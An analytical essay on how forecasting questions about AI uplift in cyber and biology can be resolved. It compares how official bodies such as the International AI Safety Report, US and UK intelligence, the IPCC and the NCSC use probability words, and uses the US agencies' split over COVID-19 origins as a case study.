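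As in biology, the wording on cyber varies within a single edition. The 2026 report's summary box on cyberattacks says it is uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale of attacks, but a few pages later the report states that AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale". The executive summary says that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in a competition, while the section on cyberattacks adds that the organisers had introduced those vulnerabilities for the contest. In both cases, the outcome of a question could depend on which page the resolver read.

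Manifold's clause does not cover cyberattacks, but replacing "create CBRN threats" with "carry out cyberattacks" would extend it to them. On a generous reading, the interim report already satisfies the adapted clause, because it states that general-purpose AI systems "reduce the cost, technical know-how, and expertise needed to conduct ...". The same section contains the weaker claim that AI "may lower the barrier to entry".

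The first edition would also satisfy the adapted clause, although it limits the reduction in expertise to individual steps of an attack. The clearest statement about entry barriers in the Key Update is Europol's, on malicious chatbots. The 2026 edition itself states that tools on underground markets "lower the skill threshold for conducting attacks". A strict resolver would reject all of these statements because they lack the word "materially".

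For cyber, the generous answer hardly changes between May 2024 and February 2026, even though the evidence changes a great deal. A cyber question with this clause could have resolved YES in May 2024 based on a few demonstrations. That implies a high f (the chance of an announcement without real uplift), so a YES would have been weak evidence of what attackers could do.

The reports are more consistent on autonomy. The interim report describes models as unable to carry out multi-step tasks that require long planning. According to the first edition, published AI systems had not yet broken into real networks on their own, and the 2026 edition adds that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. A question on whether a later edition reports such an attack would depend less on how adjectives are read, although the question writer would still have to define "autonomous".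 The December 2025 cut-off also matters, because an attack reported in January 2026 came too late for the edition published in February.

### The United States and the United Nations panel

An official of the US Department of Commerce sat on the Expert Advisory Panel for the interim report and the first edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) names no US nominee. It lists 29 nations on the panel, which are the first edition's 30 minus the United States. The Key Update still gave the number as 30 in October 2025, so the change may have come late.

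At the launch, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition. He said US officials had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment. It is unclear whether officials objected to the content or were withdrawing from international commitments in general. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before.

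The refusal does not directly affect a question like Manifold's, because the criteria require a statement in the Report, not any government's support. It also shows that a government cannot stop publication by withdrawing its nominee, which is a strength of the process. The effect of comments on drafts is harder to assess, because a reader of the finished text cannot tell whether the US comments changed any sentence on biology or cyber before the officials decided not to sign.

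Since July 2026, question writers have had a second international review they might name as a judge. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and presented its preliminary report that month, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. US officials took part in the meeting at working level. The panel's members argue that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes nearly the same problem and calls it the "evidence dilemma".

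The resemblance is not surprising, since Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The two bodies have different members and mandates, but they must draw largely on the same published studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent bodies would be. Suppose a forecaster gives uplift a 50% chance of being real, and each body would announce it with probability 0.5 if it is real and 0.05 if it is not. One announcement raises the forecaster's probability to about 91%, and a second, independent one would raise it to about 99%. If the second body only repeats the first, the probability stays at about 91%.

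## Probability words in official assessments

Intelligence agencies had trouble with hedges long before anyone wrote reports on AI. In March 1951, the US agencies concluded in a joint estimate that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the board that approved the wording, described what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

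A few days after the estimate came out, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds "serious possibility" meant. Kent replied that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

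If a forecasting question had asked whether US intelligence thought an attack more likely than not, the people who wrote the estimate would have disagreed about the answer. A follow-up review, *NIE-29/1* (1951), repeated the phrase. The Soviet satellite states had become better able to attack with little warning, and in the agencies' view this gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion. But because the phrase had no number attached, nobody could tell how much the estimated probability had changed.

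Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to assign numerical odds to probability words. They first took 11 expressions and gave each a number, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They then started with the numbers instead and used only five bands. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 percentage points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12.

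Kent did not assign a number to "possible". He wanted analysts to use it, without an adjective in front, only for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they could not estimate. He accepted "could" as a synonym but pointed out that it also describes a capability. For example, an analyst might say that the Soviets could develop a particular radar even if nobody has evidence that they are doing so.

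The word "can" in the 2026 International AI Safety Report's claim about expertise barriers is ambiguous in the same way. It may describe what models are able to do or be a cautious way of saying what is already happening, and the claim includes no probability under either reading.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that artificial definitions gave language a false precision. He conceded that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully a writer chose the word, and he gave up on printing his chart in every estimate. According to a CIA history, the US Defense Intelligence Agency went further in January 1976 and experimented with percentages in two of its major product lines.

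### Three scales

Official bodies now publish scales of the kind Kent wanted. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets one for all US intelligence agencies in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). British agencies use the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments.

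| US intelligence | UK intelligence (approximate) | IPCC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to below 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
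| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to below 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

"Likely" starts at 55% on both the US and UK intelligence scales and at 66% on the IPCC scale. An assessor who gives a claim a 60% chance would therefore call it "likely" on either intelligence scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. A question that accepts "likely" from any official body would set a different probability threshold depending on which body made the assessment.

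The upper limits differ even more. The IPCC's bands are nested, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The US bands are separate, so if a question's criteria require the word "likely", a resolver who reads them literally might reject "very likely", even though it is a stronger finding. Question writers can avoid this by asking for "likely or higher".

The UK scale also has gaps between its bands, such as the one from 75% to 80%. Most don't affect a question with its threshold at "likely", but the gap from 50% to 55% does. A British analyst who gives a claim a 52% chance has to choose between "realistic possibility", which would resolve the question NO, and "likely", which would resolve it YES. A US analyst with the same estimate would write "roughly even chance". The UK figures are approximate and the IPCC's boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, so a resolver should go by the word the assessor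 chose and not try to infer a number from it.

The term "realistic possibility" resembles the phrase that caused Kent's trouble, but the agencies have assigned it a probability range. Without the scale, few readers would guess that it means slightly less than an even chance.

### What readers make of the words

A published probability range for a word helps only if readers use it or would have guessed something similar. Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's article. The respondents broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" mean, but not on "possible" or many verb forms, a group that includes "may" and "could".

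These people wrote or read intelligence for a living, and there is little reason to expect the users of a prediction market to agree more. The finding is a problem for questions on AI uplift, because the International AI Safety Report's recent claims about biology depend on verbs of this kind.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may interpret the same likelihood term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. "Unlikely" might therefore suggest different odds for a pandemic than for rain. They also note that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and they suggest that authors consider giving both figures.

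Practitioners don't always follow the official definitions either. A writer in The Cipher Brief claims that US analysts seldom consult the directive's scale, and finds it restrictive and cumbersome. The same writer seems to rank "likely" above "probable", though ODNI treats the two as equivalent. This is one person's opinion, but it is a reason to prefer authorities that print the scale in the assessment itself, where both its writers and the resolver can see it.

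### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the probability an assessor gives to a claim, and a confidence level is the assessor's rating of the evidence behind that judgement. Suppose two institutes each give a 65% chance that a chatbot helps novices plan an attack, the first based on ten large trials and the second on one small trial. Both would write "likely", but the first might report high confidence and the second low. One more trial might move the second institute's estimate to 30% or 90%, but would barely affect the first's.

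"Low confidence" does not mean "improbable". A question that asks for a rating of "likely" or higher should resolve YES on "likely, with low confidence" but not on "unlikely, with high confidence". Agencies do publish low-confidence judgements, as several US agencies did on the origin of COVID-19.

UK government analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A resolver may therefore find the two in separate sentences, and needs to know which one the criteria refer to.

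The IPCC has five confidence levels, from very low to very high, based on the evidence and on how much experts agree. Its findings usually carry either a confidence level or a likelihood. A likelihood given alone implies high or very high confidence. A confidence level given alone provides no probability, because under the guidance confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". A finding "with high confidence" that AI has lowered barriers would sound like a clear YES, even though it contains no term from the likelihood scale.

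This could happen often if an AI review copied the climate panel's system. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three of the panel's special reports, found that they continued a marked rise in the use of confidence terms. The study also reports criticism that the panel's authors had applied the system inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remained unclear.

Confidence levels are also of little use if nobody explains them. According to the US government's National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was one of several that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well agencies express uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007.

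### Scaled words on AI: the National Cyber Security Centre

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has applied such a scale to AI's effect on attackers' capability in two assessments, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). These are the closest existing models for an official finding on uplift that a forecasting question could use. Both print the UK yardstick near the top, under the heading "How likely is a 'realistic possibility'?"

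The January 2024 assessment also grades the size of the uplift that the NCSC expected over the following two years. The grades run from minimal to moderate uplift, then plain "uplift", then significant uplift. They differ by type of attacker and by stage of an attack:

| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Less-skilled attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance (researching a target) | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
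| Social engineering, phishing and passwords | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Tools, such as malware | Realistic possibility of uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement (spreading through a network) | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration (taking data out) | Uplift | Uplift |

The less-skilled group consists of hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists with "novice cyber skills" and few resources. According to the NCSC, AI would help a novice a lot with a phishing email but not at all with moving through a network after breaking in. The grades record this difference, which is lost in the Manifold clause because it covers only whether AI has lowered barriers in general.

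The NCSC also says that, up to 2025, less-skilled attackers "will almost certainly benefit from significant capability uplifts" in low-sophistication operations such as spear-phishing (deceptive messages aimed at a particular person). It specifies the attackers, the task, the size of the effect, the likelihood and a date, but no explicit baseline, though the natural comparison is with the same attackers without AI. It doesn't define its grades of uplift in numbers, so readers can rank them but can't tell how much help "significant uplift" represents.

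The grades are not entirely consistent. For the middle group of attackers, which includes companies that sell hacking tools to states, the table gives plain "uplift" for social engineering and exfiltration. The text gives only "moderate" uplift for the same activities and most of the same attackers. The forecast in the text covers eighteen months and the one in the table covers two years, which might explain the difference. Even so, a question with its threshold at plain "uplift" could resolve either way.

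Both assessments also make claims about novices without using any word from the yardstick. A key judgement in January 2024 was that AI "lowers the barrier" for novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists. In May 2025 the NCSC wrote that criminals selling AI tools as a service "will uplift (from a low base)" the same groups. As worded, these statements are more certain than "almost certainly", but it isn't clear that the NCSC meant them that way. The British standards require analysts to use the yardstick and, according to PHIA, to explain any other probability wording.

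The NCSC's statements from 2024 and 2025 suggest that a missing probability word doesn't mean much. In January 2024 the agency stated, without a probability word, that attackers of all types were already using AI. Sixteen months later it wrote that attackers were "almost certainly" already using it, for tasks from reconnaissance to basic malware. One drafter probably added a qualifier that another had left out. Read strictly, the change would mean that the agency had become slightly less sure while evidence of such use was growing.

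Press releases can omit the yardstick's probability terms. The key judgement in the January 2024 assessment was that improved access for novices "will likely contribute" to the worldwide threat from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. In the NCSC press release, AI was "expected to" increase that threat. "Expected" isn't on the yardstick, so a resolver should use the assessment, not the press release.

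In May 2025 the NCSC judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks "unlikely to 2027". On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25–35%. One such attack in that period would not by itself show that the assessment was wrong, because about three in ten events correctly given that probability should happen. A forecasting question on whether such an attack will happen would need a definition of "advanced" and an exact deadline, since "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

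Some of the scaled judgements also depend on conditions. The May 2025 assessment gives a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, but only if defences lag or don't change. A resolver who copied the probability without the condition would misstate the NCSC's judgement.

The NCSC is part of the government but describes its judgements as independent. Outsiders can't check the classified intelligence it draws on. The January 2024 assessment opens with a policy comment about AI's benefits to defenders and to society. The comment is separate from the judgements and doesn't show that ministers influenced them, but the government chose to introduce a finding about danger this way. Neither assessment gives a confidence rating, though the British system provides for one, so readers can't tell how easily new evidence might change the likelihoods.

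### "Likely" in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues use similar words in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In a table in the section on cyberattacks, they judge whether AI contributed to 2024 and 2025 trends in several kinds of malicious activity. They consider AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to the continuing high level of influence operations. AI also appears to have played some part in the theft of data and passwords and in the development of attacks, but is "likely" secondary to other factors.

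The Report gives no numerical ranges for these words in the table, its caption or the introduction. A resolver who borrowed a scale would get different ranges depending on which one they chose. "Very likely" means 80–95% to a US analyst and 90–100% to an IPCC author, and the UK yardstick doesn't include it. The table does give reasons for its ratings. It rates the contribution to phishing "very likely" because the task is clearly within AI's abilities and several sources report its use by multiple attackers. For influence operations, it cites only the reports of use. These reasons help a reader rank the two claims, but they don't give a probability for either.

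The same table includes probability words quoted from other sources, such as a prediction that influence operations "will almost certainly increase" in sophistication and volume. Bengio and colleagues cite this as evidence for a trend, and any probability scale behind the phrase belongs to the body that wrote it. A search for "almost certainly" would therefore find a sentence that is not the Report's own finding about AI.

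The table's ratings also mostly don't measure uplift. AI could contribute to a rise in phishing by helping skilled criminals send more messages, without making any novice more capable. The writers come closest to uplift when they discuss data theft, judging that some attackers "would be unlikely to launch their attacks without AI systems". This is a comparison with a baseline of no AI, but they don't say who these attackers are or how many there are. In the next row, they say it is unclear whether AI has enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own level of sophistication.

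### A criterion tied to a published scale

Question writers can use a scale to remove one of the doubts about the Manifold clause: whether a hedged sentence is enough. The NCSC deals with cyberattacks, so a version for it might read:

> This question resolves YES if the National Cyber Security Centre publishes an assessment during 2027 that rates the following claim "likely" or higher on the probability scale printed in that assessment: AI gives novice attackers a significant uplift in at least one kind of cyberattack. "Likely", "probable", "highly likely" and "almost certain" all count, and so do their adverbs. A sentence without a term from the scale does not count. Confidence ratings do not affect the resolution.

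Suppose that in 2027 the NCSC repeated, with a new date, its January 2024 judgement that novices "will almost certainly benefit from significant capability uplifts" in phishing. The question would resolve YES, without the resolver needing an opinion about AI, because "almost certainly" is above "likely" on the printed scale, the attackers are novices, phishing is one kind of attack, and the NCSC calls the uplift significant.

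Suppose the NCSC had instead written that AI "can give novice attackers a significant uplift in phishing". The attackers, the task and the size of the effect are the same, but "can" is not on the scale, so this sentence would not resolve the question YES. If nothing else in the year's assessments qualified, the question would resolve NO.

Excluding "can" also affects how much a forecaster learns from a YES. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that uplift is real, and that the NCSC has a 48% chance of rating it "likely" or higher if it is real and a 4% chance if it isn't. The chance of a YES is then 26%, and a YES should raise the forecaster's probability of uplift to about 92%. If "can" also counts toward a YES, the 48% and 4% might become 76% and 48%, because a cautious agency could write "can" in either case. The chance of a YES rises to 62%, but a YES then raises the probability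 of uplift only to about 61%.

The strict rule also rejects flat statements. "AI lowers the barrier for novice cyber criminals" would not count, though most people would take it as stronger than "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues allow IPCC authors to drop the qualifier when the evidence is overwhelming, so under their guidance the rule could exclude the best-supported findings. A question writer could add that an unqualified statement in the body's own voice counts as "almost certain", while statements with "can", "could", "may" or "might" do not count. But the NCSC seems to add and omit its qualifiers casually, so this would admit some sentences that it meant less firmly.

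The threshold is also a choice. "Likely" on the UK scale means roughly 55–75%, so even if the NCSC's probabilities were perfectly accurate, 25–45% of the claims it rated "likely" would be false. Raising the threshold to "highly likely" would cut the share of false claims to 10–20%, but it would also miss more real effects.

Any threshold also treats all probabilities below it alike. Kent worried that calling something "unlikely" would make readers dismiss a 30% chance that deserved their attention. A 45% chance that novices can now carry out serious attacks would alarm most governments, but this question would still resolve NO. Some question writers avoid the problem by having questions resolve to a fraction instead of YES or NO.

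The scale determines only how sure the body has to be. In May 2025 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI tools would give more state and non-state groups access to AI-enabled intrusion capability. That judgement is well above the threshold, but the resolver would have to reject it because it concerns access to tools and doesn't mention novices or the size of any uplift. If the criteria named a body that publishes no scale, no statement could meet them, and the question would resolve NO whatever the body found.

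## US intelligence agencies on the origin of COVID-19

A shared scale of probability words doesn't help much when official bodies reach different answers to the same question. US intelligence agencies have disagreed publicly about the origin of COVID-19 since 2021, although they all follow the same rules on likelihood and confidence. The two main explanations are that the first person infected caught the virus from an animal or through a research-related accident. Metaculus' checklist advises against asking whether a US federal body would blame a laboratory, and the agencies' record shows that the answer would have depended heavily on details that such a question leaves out.

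### Nine positions at three dates

ODNI (2021) announced on 27 August that the agencies had completed a 90-day review for President Biden. ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID 19 Origins* gives nine positions, eight from agencies that ODNI did not name and one from the National Intelligence Council (NIC), a body inside ODNI that usually coordinates joint assessments.

Congress then passed a law requiring more disclosure, and in June 2023 ODNI (2023) published a second count that named three of the agencies. An NIC memo dated 17 January 2025 contains a third count. ODNI released a redacted copy of the memo in June 2026, after the nonprofit newsroom U.S. Right to Know had sued for it. The newsroom gives its own account in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

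| Agency | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIC and four unnamed agencies | Animal, low confidence | Animal, low confidence | Animal, confidence unclear |
| FBI | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory, moderate confidence |
| Department of Energy | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence | Laboratory, low confidence |
| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence |
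| One other unnamed agency | Undecided | Undecided | Apparently undecided |

Some entries in the table have better sources than others. ODNI gave no confidence levels in June 2023. The levels shown for that date come from FOX 26 Houston's *Another US agency assesses COVID-19 origin likely a Chinese 'lab leak'* (February 2023), which relayed what people who had read a classified report told the Wall Street Journal. The January 2025 levels come from Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article that favours the laboratory explanation but quotes the NIC memo. The last agency's position in 2025 is inferred from those of the other eight.

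At all three dates the agencies considered both explanations plausible. In 2021 and again in 2023, ODNI attributed most of the disagreement to differences in how agencies weighed intelligence reports, scientific publications and the gaps in both. The Department of Energy and the FBI reached the same conclusion "for different reasons". The nine agencies were interpreting much the same evidence, so their judgments are not independent and a count of five to three is less informative than it looks.

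Between August 2021 and January 2025, two of the three undecided agencies chose a side. None of the six bodies that had already chosen is known to have switched. A forecaster predicting which agency would move next would therefore have done well to pick an undecided one. Hart points out that every public change has been towards the laboratory explanation, but two changes are a weak basis for predicting a third.

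### What counted as a laboratory origin

The agencies' category of "laboratory-associated incident" was broader than the phrase "lab leak" suggests. ODNI's 2023 definition includes incidents during research-related sampling, so it covers a scientist infected by a bat while collecting samples in the field, even if the virus had never been inside a laboratory. The category also doesn't require an altered virus. Almost all the agencies judged that SARS-CoV-2 was not genetically engineered, including at least one of the two that favoured a laboratory-associated incident.

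A question about whether an agency will conclude that the virus "leaked from a laboratory" could therefore be narrower than anything the agencies assessed. A strict resolver might reject every finding in the table's laboratory rows.

The term also changed. In January 2025 the CIA wrote of a "research-related origin", and the NIC memo of the same month used "research-related incident". Hart quotes a footnote in the memo explaining that the new wording was for clarity and didn't reflect a change in the FBI's assessment. Without that footnote, a resolver comparing the two documents might have thought the FBI had weakened its claim. The International AI Safety Report doesn't explain whether changes in its wording on biology between editions reflect changes in its assessment.

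### New evidence, or the old evidence again

The Department of Energy's change of judgement became public in February 2023. *US Energy Department assesses Covid-19 likely resulted from lab leak* (Herb and Bertrand, 2023) cited two sources who said the department had low confidence in its new judgement. PolitiFact noted that no public document recorded the change and that officials had discussed it with reporters anonymously. Press accounts said the change was based on new intelligence.

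That description is now in dispute. U.S. Right to Know's *Energy Department’s lab-leak pivot likely not driven by new intelligence, records suggest* uses internal records to argue that new information may not have prompted the department's change of position. CIA officer James Erdman testified to the Senate in May 2026 that information that surfaced in 2022 did prompt it. ODNI's June 2023 report confirmed what the department had concluded but not why, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

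The CIA's change came from a fresh analysis of existing evidence, with no new intelligence, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had asked the agencies to review their data and form a conclusion, and had convened a panel of outside experts. William Burns, who then led the CIA, asked its analysts for a clear determination, according to a senior official cited in KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*.

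The CIA announced its conclusion on 25 January 2025, two days after John Ratcliffe became its director under President Trump. Ratcliffe had long favoured the laboratory explanation, and The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as calling an assessment of the virus's origin "a Day 1 thing for me". He decided when to make the judgement public, but the agency had already reached it under Burns, and the NIC memo recorded the change on 17 January.

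Burns's request is an example of pressure that favours neither side. An agency that is allowed to remain undecided will announce a conclusion only when its analysts find the evidence fairly strong. If its director insists on an answer, it may have to announce whichever explanation seems slightly more likely. This raises both s, the chance of a true announcement, and f, the chance of a false one.

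Suppose a forecaster gives a disputed event a 50% chance of having happened. An agency that is free to stay undecided has a 30% chance of announcing that the event happened if it did, and a 10% chance if it didn't. The overall chance of an announcement is then 20%, and an announcement should raise the forecaster's probability to 75%. After the director asks for a decision, the two chances might become 70% and 40%. The overall chance of an announcement rises to 55%, but an announcement should now raise the forecaster's probability only to about 64%.

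The CIA said it had low confidence in its judgement and repeated that both explanations remained plausible. Some coverage left this out. Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, criticised the Daily Mail for the headline "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab". If a question's criteria allowed "credible media reports" as evidence, a resolver who relied on that headline would have credited the CIA with a firm conclusion it had not reached.

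### When a position changes

Both changes also have several possible dates. Erdman dates the Department of Energy's new position to January 2023. Newspapers reported it in late February, and ODNI put it in a public document on 23 June. A question asking whether a second agency would favour a laboratory origin by the end of March 2023 would have resolved YES if anonymous officials' accounts counted, and NO if the criteria required a published document.

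Erdman dates the CIA's judgement to November 2024, which is hard to reconcile with CBS News' report that Sullivan ordered his review in December. The NIC memo is dated 17 January 2025 and the public statement 25 January. A question with a deadline at the end of 2024 would have resolved NO based on what was public at the time. Sixteen months later, the losing side could have objected, because Erdman's testimony placed the judgement before the deadline. Criteria that count only what an authority has published by the deadline prevent this dispute, but forecasters then have to predict declassification as well as the judgement.

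Declassification has been slow. ODNI's letter releasing the memo (ODNI 2026) listed seven other departments and agencies that had withheld information from the two documents being released. According to Hart, the memo's sentence giving the CIA's confidence as low was withheld until a further release in November 2026, nearly two years after the CIA had stated it publicly. The memo also says that two agencies changed their confidence in some judgements because of "new reporting", but ODNI has not identified the agencies, the judgements or the reporting. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb 2026) describes a continuing dispute over ODNI's claim that it can't release more.

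### Who decides what an agency thinks

Counting each agency as one vote leaves out any disagreement inside it. Erdman's testimony, which the senators Paul and Johnson (2026) sent to Ratcliffe, is the most detailed public account of how the agencies reached their positions. He testified under oath and had reviewed the subject for a group set up by Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. But he argues strongly for the laboratory explanation, and parts of his account come from other whistleblowers. The CIA called the hearing "dishonest political theater", according to Blaze Media's *Inside the Langley showdown over JFK and MK-Ultra secrets* (2026).

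According to Erdman, the CIA went from concluding that the virus had a laboratory origin to reaching no conclusion between 12 and 17 August 2021, days before the summary came out. He found no document explaining why. In late 2022 a team of ten CIA analysts looked at the question again, and eight favoured a laboratory origin. A new intelligence report then allegedly contradicted some of their evidence, and the analysts had to reassess. By March 2023 a majority still favoured a laboratory origin, including six of the seven technical experts. Managers instead wrote that the CIA "may never precisely know" the answer.

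ODNI's June 2023 report describes the CIA as unable to determine the "precise origin" of the pandemic, because both explanations relied on significant assumptions or faced conflicting reports. That matches the wording Erdman described but doesn't show that the managers were wrong to choose it. Managers are supposed to question their analysts' conclusions, and an outsider can't tell proper review from interference without seeing the evidence.

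Erdman says the NIC reached its position by a vote in the office responsible, where five of the six members chose the animal explanation. He found no other record of the reasoning, and he cites an email in which a senior NIC officer acknowledged that the council did not normally take an independent stance. If this is accurate, a vote of six people produced a position that counts as much in the tally as the FBI's.

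These allegations matter to a question writer even if some turn out to be false. In the count published in August 2021, one agency favored a laboratory origin and three were undecided. If the CIA had kept the position that Erdman says it held two weeks earlier, two would have favored a laboratory origin and two would have been undecided. Outside forecasters had no way to learn how close the CIA was to either position.

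### Four rules applied to the same record

Suppose two questions had been open in parallel, one asking whether US intelligence considers a laboratory-associated incident the most likely origin, and the other asking the same about an infected animal. Under the first rule, one agency's finding is enough for YES. The second requires a majority of all nine bodies, and the third a majority of those that have taken a side. The fourth follows a lead agency named in advance. The table gives the question that would have resolved YES under each rule:

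| Rule | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one agency | Both | Both | Both |
| Majority of all nine | Animal (5 of 9) | Animal (5 of 9) | Animal (5 of 9) |
| Majority of those taking a side | Animal (5 of 6) | Animal (5 of 7) | Animal (5 of 8) |
| Lead agency: CIA | Neither | Neither | Laboratory |
| Lead agency: Department of Energy | Neither | Laboratory | Laboratory |
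| Lead agency: FBI | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory |

In January 2025, the laboratory question would have resolved YES with the CIA as lead agency and NO under either majority rule, based on the same memo. With the CIA as lead, the answer also changes between June 2023 and January 2025, although the agency had no new intelligence. With the Department of Energy as lead, it changes between August 2021 and June 2023. Under both majority rules, the answer is NO throughout.

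Under the rule that any one agency is enough, two contradictory questions both resolve YES. The rule is a reasonable way to find out whether anyone in the government takes an explanation seriously, but it can't show which explanation the government prefers. The Manifold market on CBRN uplift applies this rule to its four authorities. The weakness is easy to miss there because the market covers only whether AI has lowered barriers, with no companion question on whether it hasn't.

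The animal explanation has a majority of all nine only if the NIC is counted. Without the NIC, it has four agencies out of eight, exactly half, so neither question would resolve YES at any of the three dates. "All agencies" could also mean all 18 members of the US intelligence community, most of which don't appear in the count, and five of 18 is far from a majority. A question that said only "most US intelligence agencies" would leave the resolver to choose among these readings.

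If only the bodies that have taken a side are counted, the result depends less on whether the NIC is included. Without the NIC, the animal explanation still leads by four to one, four to two and four to three. But if the last undecided agency joined the laboratory side, that count would be tied at four to four, and the rule would need a provision for ties.

The lead-agency rule is the simplest to apply if the agency's position is public. In August 2021, no agency's position was officially public, because ODNI's summary named none of the eight agencies. A resolver would have had to use press reports or wait until June 2023. The choice of lead agency also largely decides the answer. Someone could justify choosing the FBI for its investigative role, the Department of Energy for its scientific laboratories, or the CIA for its position as the main foreign intelligence service. After August 2021,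 anyone who knew the agencies' positions could have picked a lead agency to get the result they wanted.

Requiring at least moderate confidence changes the results in the table again. In August 2021 only the FBI's finding would have qualified. Under the any-one-agency rule, the laboratory question would have resolved YES and the animal question NO, even though five of the six bodies taking a side favoured the animal explanation. With the CIA as lead agency, the laboratory question would have stayed at NO in January 2025. A resolver couldn't have applied the requirement to ODNI's June 2023 report because it gave no confidence levels.

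A question could also resolve to a fraction, such as the share of bodies favoring a laboratory origin among those that took a position. That share rose from 17% in August 2021 to 29% in June 2023 and 38% in January 2025. A fraction shows more of the disagreement than a YES or NO does, and it limits the effect of one agency changing its mind. But the 38% is a share of bodies, and nobody in the record estimated a 38% chance that the laboratory explanation is true.

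### Officials who speak over the agencies

In June 2026 ODNI released two very different accounts of the virus's origin within three days. In the January 2025 memo, which ODNI released with a letter dated 16 June, more bodies favour the animal explanation than the laboratory one. ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, a statement Gabbard's office issued on 18 June, refers to "the virus' lab-leak origins" as a fact. Çebi Demir (2026), in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*, reported that the agencies had still not reached a definitive conclusion and that nobody had independently verified the new documents.

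The statement accuses the former health official Anthony Fauci of manipulating the agencies' assessments and lying to Congress. Fauci has repeatedly denied misleading lawmakers or covering up the virus's origin. The statement gives no likelihood or confidence level and reports no change in any agency's position.

If a question had named "ODNI" as its authority, the resolver would have had to choose between the memo and the press statement. The press statement is more recent and more explicit, and it comes from the head of the organisation, but the memo was produced by the process meant to settle such judgements. A question could exclude the press statement by accepting only coordinated assessments, but if it accepted any official statement, a single political appointee could resolve it. According to ODNI's list of announcements, the office had a new director by August, so within two months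 "ODNI" could have referred to an office with different leadership and priorities.

Statements from governments and international bodies also conflict. Hart cites an April 2025 White House page that endorses the laboratory explanation, and German press reports from March 2025 that Germany's spy agency had reached the same conclusion in 2020. He also notes that a World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group leaned towards an animal origin in June 2025, but complained that China had not shared the data the group had requested. China's foreign ministry rejected the CIA's finding and cited an earlier joint mission with the WHO that had called a laboratory leak extremely unlikely.

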